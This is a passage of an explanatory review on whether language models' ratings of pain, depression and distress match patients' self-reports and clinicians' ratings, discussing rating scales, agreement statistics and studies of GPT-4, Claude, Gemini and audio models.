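# Do language models' judgments of human suffering match what patients and clinicians report?

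## Self-report, clinician ratings and how agreement is measured

Language models are programs that learn to read and write from very large amounts of text; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. Researchers now give these models a patient's account of pain, the transcript of a psychiatric interview or a doctor's notes, and ask them to score how severe the pain or depression is. Researchers can check these scores against self-report or clinician ratings. Self-report is the patient's own rating of a symptom, on a number scale or a questionnaire. A clinician rating is a severity score that a health professional gives after interviewing the patient, examining them or reading their record. The two often disagree, and did so long before any software was involved.

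No laboratory test can measure pain or depression the way a blood sample can show whether a patient is anaemic. *Medical education and distrust modulate the response of insular-cingulate network* states that clinicians assess pain mainly from self-report and indirect information, and that they systematically underestimate it, more so in women and ethnic minorities. Anyone other than the patient, whether a doctor or a language model, judges the patient's suffering as an outside observer.

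### The scales

For pain, the usual instrument is the Numeric Rating Scale, on which patients choose a number from 0 ("no pain") to 10 ("worst possible pain"). *Pain Intensity Estimation from Mobile Video Using 2D and 3D Facial Keypoints* (Lee, Kennedy and colleagues, 2020) describes two similar scales. On the Verbal Rating Scale, patients choose between no, mild, moderate and severe pain, and on the Visual Analog Scale, they mark a point on a 100-millimetre line. After surgery, moderate pain begins at roughly 45 millimetres on that line and severe pain at roughly 75. The smallest difference that matters clinically is about 10 millimetres, or one point out of ten, which is a useful benchmark when a study reports how far off a rater was.

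Depression questionnaires add up scores for individual symptoms. The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) has nine items, each covering one symptom, such as little interest or pleasure in doing things. Patients mark how often it bothered them over the past two weeks: not at all (0), several days (1), more than half the days (2) or nearly every day (3). Totals run from 0 to 27, with mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression starting at 5, 10, 15 and 20. *Evaluation of the Teaching Recovery Techniques community-based intervention for unaccompanied refugee youth* cites a change of five points as clinically relevant. The PHQ-8 leaves out the ninth item, on thoughts of death or self-harm, and has a maximum of 24. On both versions, patients rate how often a symptom occurred, not how intense it was. Someone who felt intense despair on three of the fourteen days would score 1 for it,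 but an observer who read their description of those days could reasonably rate it higher.

A total of 10 or more is the usual screening threshold. *Sex Difference in the Association between High-sensitivity C-reactive Protein and Depression* reports that, in the first validation study, this threshold identified 88% of people with major depression and correctly cleared 88% of those without it. If 100 of 1,000 people at a clinic are depressed, the threshold picks out 88 of them and 108 of the other 900, so fewer than half of the people who reach it have the disorder. A model that perfectly predicts who will score 10 or more is therefore predicting a questionnaire result rather than a diagnosis.

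Clinicians have their own depression scales. Max Hamilton published the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale in 1960, and Stuart Montgomery and Marie Åsberg published the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale in 1979. The clinician interviews the patient and scores each item. The common Hamilton version has 17 items, including mood, guilt, suicidal thoughts, sleep, agitation, anxiety and weight loss, and the Montgomery–Åsberg has ten. Most of the evidence is what the patient says, but clinicians also use what they observe. The Montgomery–Åsberg has separate items for reported sadness and apparent sadness. As *Pilot Testing in the Wild* explains, the apparent sadness item rests on visual observation, although raters can also score it reliably by telephone. A model given only a transcript lacks both the patient's appearance and their voice.

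Cancer trials use another clinician scale, the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE). Doctors and nurses grade each side effect of treatment as 1 (mild), 2 (moderate), 3 (severe), 4 (life-threatening) or 5 (death). Wintner, Sztankay and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-rater reliability of CTCAE assessments with or without EORTC patient-reported outcome data*, point out that these grades mix the severity of a symptom with the amount of medical intervention it requires. A patient worn out by fatigue that nobody would treat may therefore get a low grade, even from a clinician who listened carefully. Some of the disagreement between patients' and clinicians' ratings arises because they are answering different questions.

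### Four patients, two raters

In a hypothetical example, four patients rate their own pain 3, 5, 7 and 9 out of 10. Two raters read their accounts. Rater A gives them 1, 3, 5 and 7, and Rater B gives them 5, 6, 7 and 8. The patients' own ratings are the criterion, the score that a study treats as correct.

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores (patients: 3, 5, 7, 9) | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
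| Correlation with the patients | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean signed error (offset) | −2.0 | +0.5 |
| Average size of error, ignoring sign | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| ICC, absolute agreement, single rating | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| ICC, consistency, single rating | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| AUC for a self-report of 7 or more | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Patients rated 7 or more (truly two) | 1 | 2 |

The correlation coefficient, *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is 1 when the scores fall exactly on a rising line and 0 when they have no linear relation. It doesn't depend on how high the line sits or how steeply it rises. A's score is always the patient's minus 2, and B's is always half the patient's plus 3.5, so both raters have an *r* of 1.

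The mean signed error, or offset, is the average of the rater's score minus the criterion. A's offset of −2 fully describes its error, so adding 2 to every score would correct it. B's offset is only +0.5 because its errors (+2, +1, 0 and −1) mostly cancel. B overstates the mildest case and understates the most severe, which compresses its scores toward the middle, and adding a constant would not correct this. Detecting this pattern requires looking at the errors separately at each level of severity.

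The intraclass correlation (ICC) is a stricter measure. In its absolute-agreement form it is the share of all the variation in the scores that comes from real differences between patients:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between patients}}{\text{variance between patients} + \text{variance between raters} + \text{leftover variance}}$$

For A and the patients, the three terms are 6.67, 2 and 0, which gives an ICC of 0.77. Only the middle term, which reflects the constant two-point gap, keeps it below 1. For B, that term is close to zero, and the leftover disagreement lowers the ICC to 0.82. Another version of the statistic, the consistency form, drops the term for raters. A then scores 1 and B scores 0.80, which puts A ahead of B, so an ICC is hard to interpret unless its form is reported.

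AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies when the criterion is yes or no. It is the probability that a rater scores a random person with the condition above a random person without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. If a self-report of 7 or more counts as severe pain, both raters place the two severe patients above the other two, and both get an AUC of 1. But if a ward gave stronger medication only to patients rated 7 or higher, A's ratings would leave one of the two patients in severe pain without it, despite A's perfect AUC.

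Software can also have a high AUC for detecting pain but estimate its intensity only moderately well. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers filmed the faces of 50 children after appendix surgery and trained software on the children's own pain ratings. The software distinguished pain from no pain with an AUC of 0.91, but its intensity estimates had a correlation of only 0.47 with the children's ratings.

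Correlation and AUC don't measure calibration, which is how well the level of a score, or the confidence stated in it, matches the criterion. A and B rank the patients perfectly, but neither is well calibrated.

### Three comparisons

Comparing a model with patients and clinicians involves three pairs: model with clinician, model with patient, and clinician with patient. Good agreement in the first pair does not guarantee good agreement in the second. If rater A is the clinician and a model reproduces A's scores exactly, the model agrees perfectly with the clinician on every line of the table but is two points below the patient's own score every time.

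Constant gaps aside, even the ranking need not carry over. If a model correlates with clinicians at $r_{mc}$ and clinicians correlate with patients at $r_{cp}$, the model's correlation with patients can lie anywhere in the range

$$r_{mc}\,r_{cp} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{mc}^2)(1-r_{cp}^2)}$$

If a model's scores correlate at 0.8 with clinicians' ratings, and those ratings correlate at 0.55 with patients' self-reports, a realistic figure for depression, then the model's correlation with the self-reports could be anywhere from −0.06 to 0.94. The model might track patients better than the clinicians do, or not at all. If it has no information about the patients beyond what the clinicians' scores contain, the expected correlation is the product of the two, 0.44. Only a study that collected self-reports can show which of these is true.

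Nunes, Ferreira-Gomes and colleagues (2024), in *Computational analysis of the language of pain*, reviewed 40 studies that used computers to process descriptions of pain. Clinical notes were the most common material, and the reviewers called for more work on patients' own words. A note contains what the clinician heard, believed and thought worth writing down. If a model reads only the note and researchers check its judgment against a clinician's score, the model can pass without anyone having consulted the patient.

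### How far clinicians and patients differ

How much this matters depends on the third comparison, between patients' and clinicians' ratings. A 2018 review in the journal *Pain* covered 80 studies, published from 1990 to 2016, with 20,496 patients. In each study, patients and professionals rated the same pain within 24 hours, and the review counted a difference only if it was at least 10% of the scale, or one point out of ten. Professionals underestimated the pain in 62 studies (78%) and overestimated it in one, while 17 showed no difference. Of the 11 high-quality studies, 10 found underestimation. These results are hard to reconcile with Lee and colleagues' passing remark that observers tend to overestimate pain.

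The reviewers also found that the shortfall tended to grow with the severity of the pain. Part of this growth is statistical, because among patients selected for the highest self-reports, any second rating that correlates imperfectly with the first will on average be closer to the middle. This pattern should still worry hospitals most, because it affects the patients in the worst pain.

A count of studies doesn't show how large the average gap is in points. In *Differences in acute pain perception between patients and physicians*, for example, 77 emergency patients rated their pain 7.0 on average and their physicians rated it 6.3. Although the averages differed by only 0.7 points, physicians rated the pain lower than the patient did in 70% of cases, higher in 17% and the same in 13%. Of the patients, 48% rated their pain 8 or higher, but physicians rated only 26% of them that high. The physicians'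 scores also varied less than the patients' (a standard deviation of 2.0 against 3.1), so they resemble rater B's scores shifted downward.

Rater A has a counterpart too. In *Adverse events of targeted therapies reported by patients with cancer*, 144 patients and their nurses graded side effects from 0 to 4. Patients put weakness at 2.28 on average and nurses at 0.93; for loss of appetite the figures were 1.25 and 0.49. The two groups put the side effects in nearly the same order, with the nurses lower throughout. (Agreement on individual patients was generally poor all the same.)

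Oncology has the most detailed record of what clinicians miss, because its trials routinely collect scores from both patients and clinicians. *Developing tumor-specific PRO-CTCAE item sets* summarises an analysis of three randomised trials in which physicians under-reported 41% to 74% of symptoms, and 13% to 50% of severe ones. It also cites a review of 28 studies that found a poor to moderate association between clinicians' grades and patients' reports.

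*Concordance between clinician-reported toxicities and patient-reported symptom severity* (Filis, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which has the newest large dataset, found similar results. It compared clinicians' and patients' ratings for 1,566 women receiving chemotherapy for breast cancer. It measured agreement with weighted kappa, which corrects for chance (0 is chance agreement, 1 is complete agreement) and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Across six symptoms, two treatment groups and two points in time, kappa ranged from 0.04 to 0.37. Clinicians graded pain lower than the patient did in 23% to 38% of cases and fatigue in 36% to 54%, but vomiting, which can be seen and counted, in at most 11%.

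The study's worst figures, up to 71% too low, should be read with caution because they compare clinicians' ratings of mucositis, an inflammation of the mouth, with patients' answers about dry mouth, which is a different complaint. Filis and colleagues also state that clinicians overestimated symptoms in fewer than 5% of observations, which fits badly with their own counts of symptoms as present or absent. Halfway through treatment in one group, 253 of 658 women reported pain, and clinicians had recorded it for 108 of them, or 43%. But clinicians had also recorded pain for 95 women who reported none, 14% of the group. Clinicians missed pain more often than they recorded it in women who reported none, but the difference is smaller than the 5% figure suggests.

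Wintner and colleagues measured how closely clinicians agree in a randomised trial at 11 hospitals, where two clinicians independently graded the same patient on the same day. Among the 512 patients whose questionnaires the clinicians could not see, the absolute-agreement ICC was 0.80 for pain, 0.60 for fatigue, 0.52 for depression and 0.47 for memory problems. By the convention they follow, 0.40 to 0.59 is fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good and anything above 0.75 excellent. These figures describe the average of two clinicians' grades, which is less noisy than a single grade. For a single clinician, the ICC falls to about 0.67 for pain and 0.35 for depression. So when a model agrees only modestly with one clinician's depression score, part of the disagreement may come from noise in the clinician's score.

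Noise explains little of the gap between clinicians' and patients' ratings of pain. Two clinicians who see the same patient largely agree with each other, but the evidence suggests that clinicians as a group rate pain lower than patients do. This bias is shared, so it would be consistent in the ratings a model learns from. Showing clinicians the patient's questionnaire made little difference to their agreement on pain (again 0.80) but raised their agreement on depression to 0.65. It also raised the grades they gave. Both clinicians put depression below the lowest grade for 44% of patients without the questionnaire and 35% with it.

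Disagreement between patients and clinicians about depression is harder to express as a gap in scores, because the instruments differ in length and content, so researchers mostly report correlations. Rubene-Kesele, Dechantsreiter and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement and Divergence Between Clinician-Rated and Self-Report Measures of Depression Symptom Severity*, gave 108 patients with major depression the PHQ-9 and the Beck Depression Inventory, a 21-item self-report questionnaire, while clinicians rated them on the Hamilton and Montgomery–Åsberg scales. The two self-reports correlated at 0.66 and the two clinician scales at 0.59. Correlations between self-reports and clinician scales ranged from 0.38 (Hamilton with Beck) to 0.55 (Montgomery–Åsberg with PHQ-9), and patients with identical clinician ratings gave widely different self-reports.

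Self-reports and clinician ratings disagree only partly because they ask different questions. *A factor analytic comparison of three commonly used depression scales* examined which items from the Beck, Hamilton and Montgomery–Åsberg scales vary together in depressed inpatients. Apart from sleep, appetite and weight, the self-rated Beck items clustered separately, even though the Beck and the clinician-rated Hamilton overlap by half in the symptoms they cover. Items seem to group more by who rates them than by symptom.

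The correlation also depends heavily on when it is measured. Keller, Holtmann and colleagues (2025), in *Concordance between self- and clinician ratings of depression during inpatient treatment*, followed 224 adolescents in hospital. Self-report and clinician rating correlated at 0.40 on entry, 0.72 after four weeks and 0.78 after 28. They cite a meta-analysis of adults with a similar rise, from 0.56 to 0.77. The standard explanation is that the range of scores widened. Only patients with at least moderate depression could enter the trial, so their scores were close together at the start and small disagreements had a large effect on the correlation. Later, some had recovered and others had not, which made them easier to tell apart. Range cannot fully explain the rise, since the correlations barely changed when Keller and colleagues kept only patients with Beck scores of 20 or more. They suspect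 that the patients also came to see their various symptoms as one condition. Because correlations depend on the sample, a model tested on a mix of healthy volunteers and severely ill patients can look better than a clinician tested on an inpatient ward, even if it is no more skilled.

The measured benefit of a treatment can also depend on who rates it. *Self-reports vs clinician ratings of efficacies of psychotherapies for depression*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 91 randomised trials, found that patients reported a smaller benefit from therapy than clinicians did, by 0.12 standard deviations (0.10 where the clinicians did not know which treatment each patient had received). The difference is small, but many researchers had expected patients to overstate the benefit, because patients in these trials usually know whether they are getting therapy.

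The rater who gives the lower score is not always the less informative one. *Adverse symptom event reporting by patients vs clinicians* (Basch, Jia and colleagues, 2009) followed 163 people with lung cancer for an average of a year, with patients and clinicians independently grading the same six symptoms at each visit. Patients generally reported symptoms earlier and more often, and their reports agreed better with questionnaires on their day-to-day health. But clinicians' higher grades for fatigue, nausea and constipation were associated with a higher risk of death and emergency visits, while patients' grades for those symptoms showed no statistically significant link. Patients filed reports at 80% of visits and clinicians at 95%, so if the sickest patients were the most likely to skip the form, the missing reports would explain some of the clinicians' advantage.

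## Models scoring patients' written accounts of pain

Patients who describe their pain in their own words can include details that a 0-to-10 rating leaves out, such as how the pain began, what it stops them doing and how they expect it to develop. Clinicians rarely have time to read long accounts closely, so researchers have tried using software to score them.

*Chronic pain patient narratives allow for the estimation of current pain intensity* (Nunes, Gomes and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt to predict pain from patients' words, using simpler methods than a language model. Clinicians at a hospital in Porto interviewed 65 people with rheumatic diseases, who also marked their current pain on a Visual Analog Scale. The researchers divided these ratings into mild (38 patients), moderate (12) and severe (15), then trained software to predict each patient's category from the words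 they used. The best of the initial versions scored 0.58 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, while calling everyone mild would have scored 0.43. It recognised 92% of the mild cases but only 2 of the 15 severe ones, labelling 11 of those 15 as mild. It had few severe cases to learn from, and guessing "mild" was usually correct. The software also ignored negation, so it could not distinguish a patient who said they were worried from one who said they were not.

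Later work compared the meaning of whole sentences. *Turning Patients' Open-Ended Narratives of Chronic Pain Into Quantitative Measures* used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a sentence means, to measure how close sentences in interviews with back pain patients came to statements such as "I am satisfied with my capacity for work". These scores differed between patients with low and high pain and were strongly related to how satisfied patients said they were with their capacity for work.

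A researcher can ask a language model to score a text without giving it training examples or reference sentences. Two studies have done this with texts by patients who also filled in questionnaires, and human raters scored the same texts.

### GPT-4 and 43 people with fibromyalgia

*Exploring the Capacity of Large Language Models to Assess the Chronic Pain* (Amidei, Nieto and colleagues, 2025) used narratives by 43 people with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes chronic pain. The patients completed several questionnaires, then wrote in Spanish about their pain, its history, its effect on their lives and the treatments they had tried. For an earlier study, a psychologist and a physiotherapist had rated the severity and disability expressed in each narrative from 0 to 10. In April 2024, Amidei and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4, now several generations old, rate the same texts. They ran it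 ten times at each of two settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. The results were similar at both settings, and the figures below are for temperature 1, the default.

| Agreement on severity | Expert 1 with Expert 2 | GPT-4 with Expert 1 | GPT-4 with Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Weighted agreement | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Gwet's AC2 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
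| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

GPT-4 agrees with the experts slightly better than they agree with each other in some rows of the table, about as well in others, and clearly worse in the rest. Exact agreement counts only identical scores, while weighted agreement gives partial credit for near misses. With the usual weights, scores one point apart on a scale from 0 to 10 get 98% of full credit, and scores two points apart get about 95%.

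Most scores in this study fell between 6 and 10, so even scores given to the wrong patients would usually be close. The published figures imply that pairing the scores at random would produce a weighted agreement of about 0.89. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

For GPT-4 and Expert 1, that is (0.94 − 0.89) / (1 − 0.89), or about 0.45. Gwet's AC2 has the same form but estimates chance agreement differently. Its estimate here is between 0.6 and 0.7, so the same observed agreement gives a much higher coefficient.

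Amidei and colleagues favour AC2 because the other coefficients can be misleadingly low when most scores fall at one end of a scale. AC2 is a reasonable choice for checking whether two raters usually give similar scores. But a clinic would also want to know whether the model can tell badly affected patients from less affected ones, and alpha is more informative about that.

Part of the shortfall in alpha arises because GPT-4 gave higher scores than the experts. Its mean severity rating was 8.08, while the experts' means were 7.42 and 7.30. The paper reports this difference in a column labelled MAE, which normally stands for mean absolute error, but the entries are negative, so they must be signed errors (the expert's score minus the model's). On average, GPT-4 scored severity 0.72 points higher than the experts did and disability 0.35 points higher. Because positive and negative errors cancel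 in a signed average, the typical error on disability is much larger than 0.35.

GPT-4's root mean square error, in which errors don't cancel and large ones count more, was 1.19 for severity and 1.44 for disability. These errors look acceptable next to the differences between the two experts, which were 1.15 and 1.56 on the same measure. Giving every patient the experts' average score, without reading the accounts, would have produced errors of 1.45 and 1.98. GPT-4 improved on that by only about a quarter of a point for severity and by about half a point for disability.

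GPT-4's scores also varied less than the experts'. Their standard deviation was 1.02 for severity, against 1.38 and 1.72 for the experts, and 1.32 for disability, against 2.12 and 2.05. The model seldom gave a 5 or lower and avoided 10. Its scores were compressed, like rater B's in the earlier example, and also shifted upward.

GPT-4 ranked patients in much the same order as the two experts. The published means, spreads and errors imply that its severity scores correlated at about 0.65 with one expert's and 0.75 with the other's, while the experts' scores correlated with each other at about 0.75. The model did slightly worse on disability, with correlations of roughly 0.6 and 0.7, compared with 0.72 between the experts.

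### Agreement with the patients themselves

The patients' main questionnaire was the Revised Fibromyalgia Impact Questionnaire, a 20-item self-report on symptoms and daily functioning over the past seven days, scored from 0 to 100. The experts' average ratings correlated with it at 0.41 for severity and 0.44 for disability. GPT-4's correlations were 0.43 and 0.49 at temperature 1, and 0.36 and 0.42 at temperature 0. With 43 patients, a correlation of 0.43 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.65, so these differences are too small to show whether the model or the experts matched the patients' scores more closely.

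Results for the other questionnaires were similar. On depression, the experts' ratings correlated with the patients' self-reports at 0.44 and 0.46, and GPT-4's at 0.41 and 0.45. Neither the experts' ratings nor GPT-4's correlated significantly with the patients' self-reported fear of movement.

These correlations are modest, but the raters and the questionnaire measured somewhat different things. A patient might write about fifteen years of illness, while the questionnaire covers one week. It also measures the overall impact of fibromyalgia, not just pain, so even perfect ratings of pain would not produce a correlation of 1.

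GPT-4's scores may contain information about the patients that the experts' ratings lack. If the scores contained only the information in those ratings, their expected correlation with the impact questionnaire would be about 0.31 for both severity and disability. The observed correlations were higher, but the sample is too small to rule out chance.

The study cannot show whether GPT-4 scored pain too high. Amidei and colleagues say it tends to overestimate pain slightly, which assumes that the experts' ratings are correct. But clinicians usually rate pain lower than patients do, so GPT-4's scores, which were 0.7 points above those of two clinicians, could be closer to the patients' own. Checking this would require each patient's rating of the same thing on the same 0-to-10 scale.

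GPT-4's higher scores are more surprising given its instructions, which were to act as an expert psychologist and to score "without inflation". The prompt also included two reminders to consider coping strategies and support that might lower the perceived severity or disability, but none to look for patients who play down their pain. The definitions given to the experts did not mention inflation or coping. GPT-4 might have scored even higher under a neutral prompt, but the study did not test one.

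Telling a model to lower its severity score for patients who cope well also risks confusing coping with pain. Someone who manages constant pain well may be less disabled by it without hurting any less. The two are hard to separate in the paper's example of GPT-4's reasoning, where the model gave a severity of 4 to a patient who had reduced their flare-ups through changes in diet and lifestyle. The model's explanation included praise for the patient's "proactive approach", but it also cited a fall in pain from between 8 and 9 to between 3 and 4, figures that appear to come from the narrative, so the score could reflect the coping, the figures or both.

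Amidei and colleagues also asked two pain specialists to judge GPT-4's scores and explanations. Both approved, giving average marks between 5.4 and 6.9 out of 7. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with independent ratings, because the specialists saw GPT-4's answers before giving their opinions and both were co-authors. One of them gave all 43 disability explanations a 6 when asked whether they adequately represented the patient's narrative.

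### Four models and a writing task

Lee, You and Dildine (2026), in *Assessing Pain Catastrophizing Through Free-Text Responses*, found a much larger gap between agreement with observers and agreement with patients. They used data from an experiment with 91 adults taking opioids long term for chronic pain to study pain catastrophizing, which means dwelling on pain, magnifying its threat and feeling helpless about it.

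The patients first completed a questionnaire on how much they catastrophize in general (trait catastrophizing). The experimenters then randomly assigned them to write for ten minutes about a good pain day, their worst flare-up or whatever came to mind. Afterwards, they held one hand in 4°C water for up to two minutes, then answered six questions about how much they had catastrophized during that test (state catastrophizing).

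Four models rated each text from 0 (no catastrophizing) to 1 (high catastrophizing). Two of three researchers also rated each text, without being told which topic the patient had been assigned. Their ratings agreed closely (ICC = 0.94). The table shows how the models' scores correlated with the human ratings and with the patients' own answers. The column on the assigned topic is calculated from the paper's test statistics.

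| Model | Correlation with human raters | Variation in scores explained by topic | Correlation with state self-report | Correlation with trait self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.86 | 54% | below 0.19 | not significant |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.85 | 35% | below 0.19 | not significant |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.80 | 25% | below 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 16% | 0.22 | 0.28 |

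(The paper's abstract gives the two trait correlations in the opposite order.) Only Gemini's correlation with state catastrophizing was statistically significant, with a confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.41. This interval is too wide to show that Gemini was better than the others, especially as the researchers tested each model against many measures. None of the models' scores correlated significantly with pain intensity at any point. The researchers had expected this, because they had asked the models to rate catastrophizing, and people can have severe pain without catastrophizing.

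The random assignment of topics partly explains why models agree more with human raters than with patients. A patient told to describe their worst flare-up will write a darker text than one told to describe a good day, whatever their usual way of thinking about pain. That difference is clear from the text, which makes it easier for models and human raters to agree. But it also means that much of the variation in the scores comes from the assigned topic rather than the person, so agreement with patients is harder to reach.

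Patients' state scores barely differed between the writing groups, so the correlation among patients who wrote on the same topic can be estimated by dividing each correlation by the square root of the share of variation that the topic does not explain. This raises the upper limit for GPT-4o mini from 0.19 to 0.28 and the figure for Gemini from 0.22 to 0.24. The topic therefore weakened the correlations, but they would have been low without it.

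Timing also matters. The state questionnaire asked about the cold water, while the texts concerned the patients' chronic pain or something else. Between writing and answering the questionnaire, patients in the good-day and flare-up groups had also chosen a coping statement to repeat aloud during the cold-water test, such as "I can't control my pain". All four models' scores correlated with the anxiety patients reported before and just after the writing task, at 0.24 to 0.41, but only Llama's correlated with the anxiety they reported after the cold-water test, at 0.21. The texts evidently contained some information about how patients felt around the time of writing, and the cold water may have obscured it.

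Patients' own trait and state reports of catastrophizing correlated at only 0.37. It would be unreasonable to expect a stranger's reading of a ten-minute text to predict the state score much better than that, so a correlation of 0.22 looks less like a complete failure.

Lee, You and Dildine suggest that text scores and questionnaires capture different aspects of catastrophizing, because the models' scores differed between the writing groups and the questionnaire scores did not. They argue that researchers should reconsider the state questionnaire's scope. This interpretation is too strong, because the experimenters chose what each group wrote about, so a difference between the texts was almost guaranteed. The questionnaire may have shown no difference because the groups catastrophized about the cold water to the same degree.

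Another possibility, suggested by the correlations with anxiety, is that the models were partly rating general distress. The paper reports that the models' scores were related to negative feelings about as strongly as the state questionnaire was. The models' scores could then correlate poorly with the patients' because the models detected that someone was upset but not whether that person felt helpless about their pain.

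The paper does not report how well the human raters' scores correlated with the patients' answers. Those correlations would help to choose between these explanations. If they were also near 0.2, the texts probably contained too little information for any reader, and if they were much higher, the models missed something that people could see. Amidei and colleagues did make this comparison and found that GPT-4 and the experts had the same modest success.

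When the study's researchers submitted all the texts together, the models gave arbitrary scores to empty responses, so the researchers had to submit each text separately. A clinic that processed patients' forms in batches could get a plausible-looking score for someone who had written nothing.

### Voices and faces

A written account leaves out the patient's voice, which can get louder or change pitch with pain. Some newer models accept sound directly, and *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (Li, Dong and Vesal, 2026) tested whether seven of them could use it. The recordings came from 51 people who had put a hand in painfully cold or warm water and rated their pain from 1 to 10. In some recordings the speakers read neutral sentences unrelated to pain, and in others they said their pain rating aloud.

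The models had to separate ratings of 1 to 3 ("no pain") from ratings of 4 to 10 ("pain"). Their accuracy, averaged over the two categories, was 89% to almost 100% when the speaker stated the rating, but only 48% to 50% with the neutral sentences, about what guessing would achieve. Giving the models another clip of the same speaker, or 20 correctly labelled clips, hardly helped. Most models answered "no pain" for nearly all the neutral clips, but OpenAI's gpt-realtime reported pain in 85% of those from speakers whose ratings counted as "no pain".

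The recordings did contain some evidence of pain, since a conventional program that used measurements such as loudness and pitch reached 66% on speakers outside its training data. Gemini 3.1 Pro could not pick out the more painful of two clips from the audio alone, but it could use similar measurements when Li and colleagues supplied them as text. Its accuracy rose from about 50% to 82% with the measurements and the recording, and to 89% with the measurements alone.

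The study used brief pain in a laboratory and did not test whether doctors or nurses could do better with the same clips. Its results still suggest caution when a model scores well on patients' speech. People often mention a number when a doctor asks about pain, and a model can repeat that number without judging the pain itself. The same applies to written narratives, such as the one in which GPT-4 gave a 4 to a patient whose pain was between 3 and 4.

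Most research on faces uses purpose-built software instead of language models. *Real-Time Estimation of Numerical Rating Scale (NRS) Scores* (Uejima, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates a 0-to-10 pain score from the emotions it detects in a video. *Facial Expression-based Pain Detection* (Tarkhan, Bijani and colleagues, 2026) describes one developed with 50 patients recovering from surgery. Both systems are meant for patients who cannot easily describe their pain. Systems that combine face and voice can still be inaccurate. *Pain Level Classification from Speech Using GRU-Mixer Architecture with Log-Mel Spectrogram Features* describes an emergency-department system that used both and was right 72% of the time with two levels of pain and 52% with three.

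Systems that assess pain from faces are often tested against labels that come from neither the patient's self-report nor a clinician's rating of the patient's overall condition. In one collection of recordings that the same paper describes, eight observers labelled pain intensity by looking at people's expressions. *Dual-stream transformer approach for pain assessment using visual-physiological data modeling* notes that labels can also reflect the experimental setup, such as the strength of the stimulus. A system can match either kind of label and still be wrong about how much pain the person felt.

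### A larger test on veterans' records

The studies of written accounts are small, and the patients in them wrote for researchers. A project at the US Department of Veterans Affairs will test models on ordinary medical notes from 3,725 veterans with chronic muscle, bone or joint pain. Zhang, Wilson and colleagues published the plan in October 2026 as *Extraction of Pain Severity and Functional Interference From Clinical Narratives* and expect results in the first half of 2027.

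The veterans used the PEG scale to rate, from 0 to 10, their pain and how much it interfered with their enjoyment of life and with their general activity. The researchers count 7 or more as severe. They will first compare two language models with three experts who read notes from 600 encounters. The better model will then label a much larger set of notes, and the researchers will use those labels to train a smaller model that can process every patient's records. Finally, they will compare the smaller model's output with what the veterans reported.

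The target for this last comparison is an AUC of at least 0.75 on each of the three ratings. The researchers will also test calibration, such as whether the proportion of patients the model identifies as having severe pain matches the proportion who report it. They will check whether the results differ by age, sex, diagnosis and clinic type, and whether the results worsen as the gap between the note and the survey grows from a week to six months.

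The notes may limit how well any model can do. In a preliminary run on 6,747 notes that contained the word "pain", a model found some description of the pain's severity in 71%, but of its effect on enjoyment of life in only 14%. It identified severe interference with enjoyment in 88 notes, about 1%. The main analysis ranks patients by the share of their notes that describe severe problems. A veteran whose doctor wrote about pain but never asked how it affected their enjoyment of life would therefore rank at the bottom for that question, alongside patients who had said the effect was not severe.

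## Models compared with clinicians on interviews and clinical notes

Interviews give a model more information than a short written account because the interviewer asks about symptoms one by one and follows up vague answers. The interviewer usually rates the patient too, so researchers have a rating to compare with the model's. Almost every study of this kind compares the model with a clinician's rating rather than the patient's self-report.

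### Interviews with Korean cancer patients

The most detailed comparison is *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026). Three psychiatrists who specialise in cancer care interviewed 101 patients at three South Korean hospitals. During each interview they rated 39 items from 0 to 3, covering psychiatric symptoms, physical symptoms and how much these interfered with the patient's life. A score of 2 or 3 meant the symptom was clinically significant. Three models, all now several generations old, then read the Korean transcripts and scored the same items. Faulty recordings eliminated eight item ratings, which left 3,931 per model to compare with the psychiatrists' ratings.

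| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC, absolute agreement, single rating | 0.872 | 0.838 | 0.816 |
| Exactly the same score as the psychiatrist | 84% | 80% | 79% |
| Disagreements about whether a symptom was significant | 248 | 301 | 355 |
| Model higher than psychiatrist | 142 (57%) | 211 (70%) | 225 (63%) |
| Ambiguous speech | 97 (39%) | 88 (29%) | 118 (33%) |
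| Definite overestimates | 73 | 145 | 141 |
| Definite underestimates | 78 | 68 | 96 |

The models agreed with the psychiatrists' original scores almost as closely as another psychiatrist did. That psychiatrist re-rated 30 of the patients without seeing the original scores, and the ICC was 0.91. The ICC pools all the items, which probably raises it for every rater. Some symptoms are common in cancer patients and others are rare, so a model's ICC reflects how well it predicts which symptoms are common as well as how well it tells patients apart. Exact agreement is even easier to reach, because the psychiatrists gave a 0 in 54% of cases.

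On average, all three models judged more symptoms per patient to be significant than the psychiatrists did. The psychiatrists averaged 7.4, compared with 7.7 for GPT-4o, 8.3 for Gemini and 8.6 for Claude. The difference from the psychiatrists was statistically significant for Claude and Gemini but not for GPT-4o.

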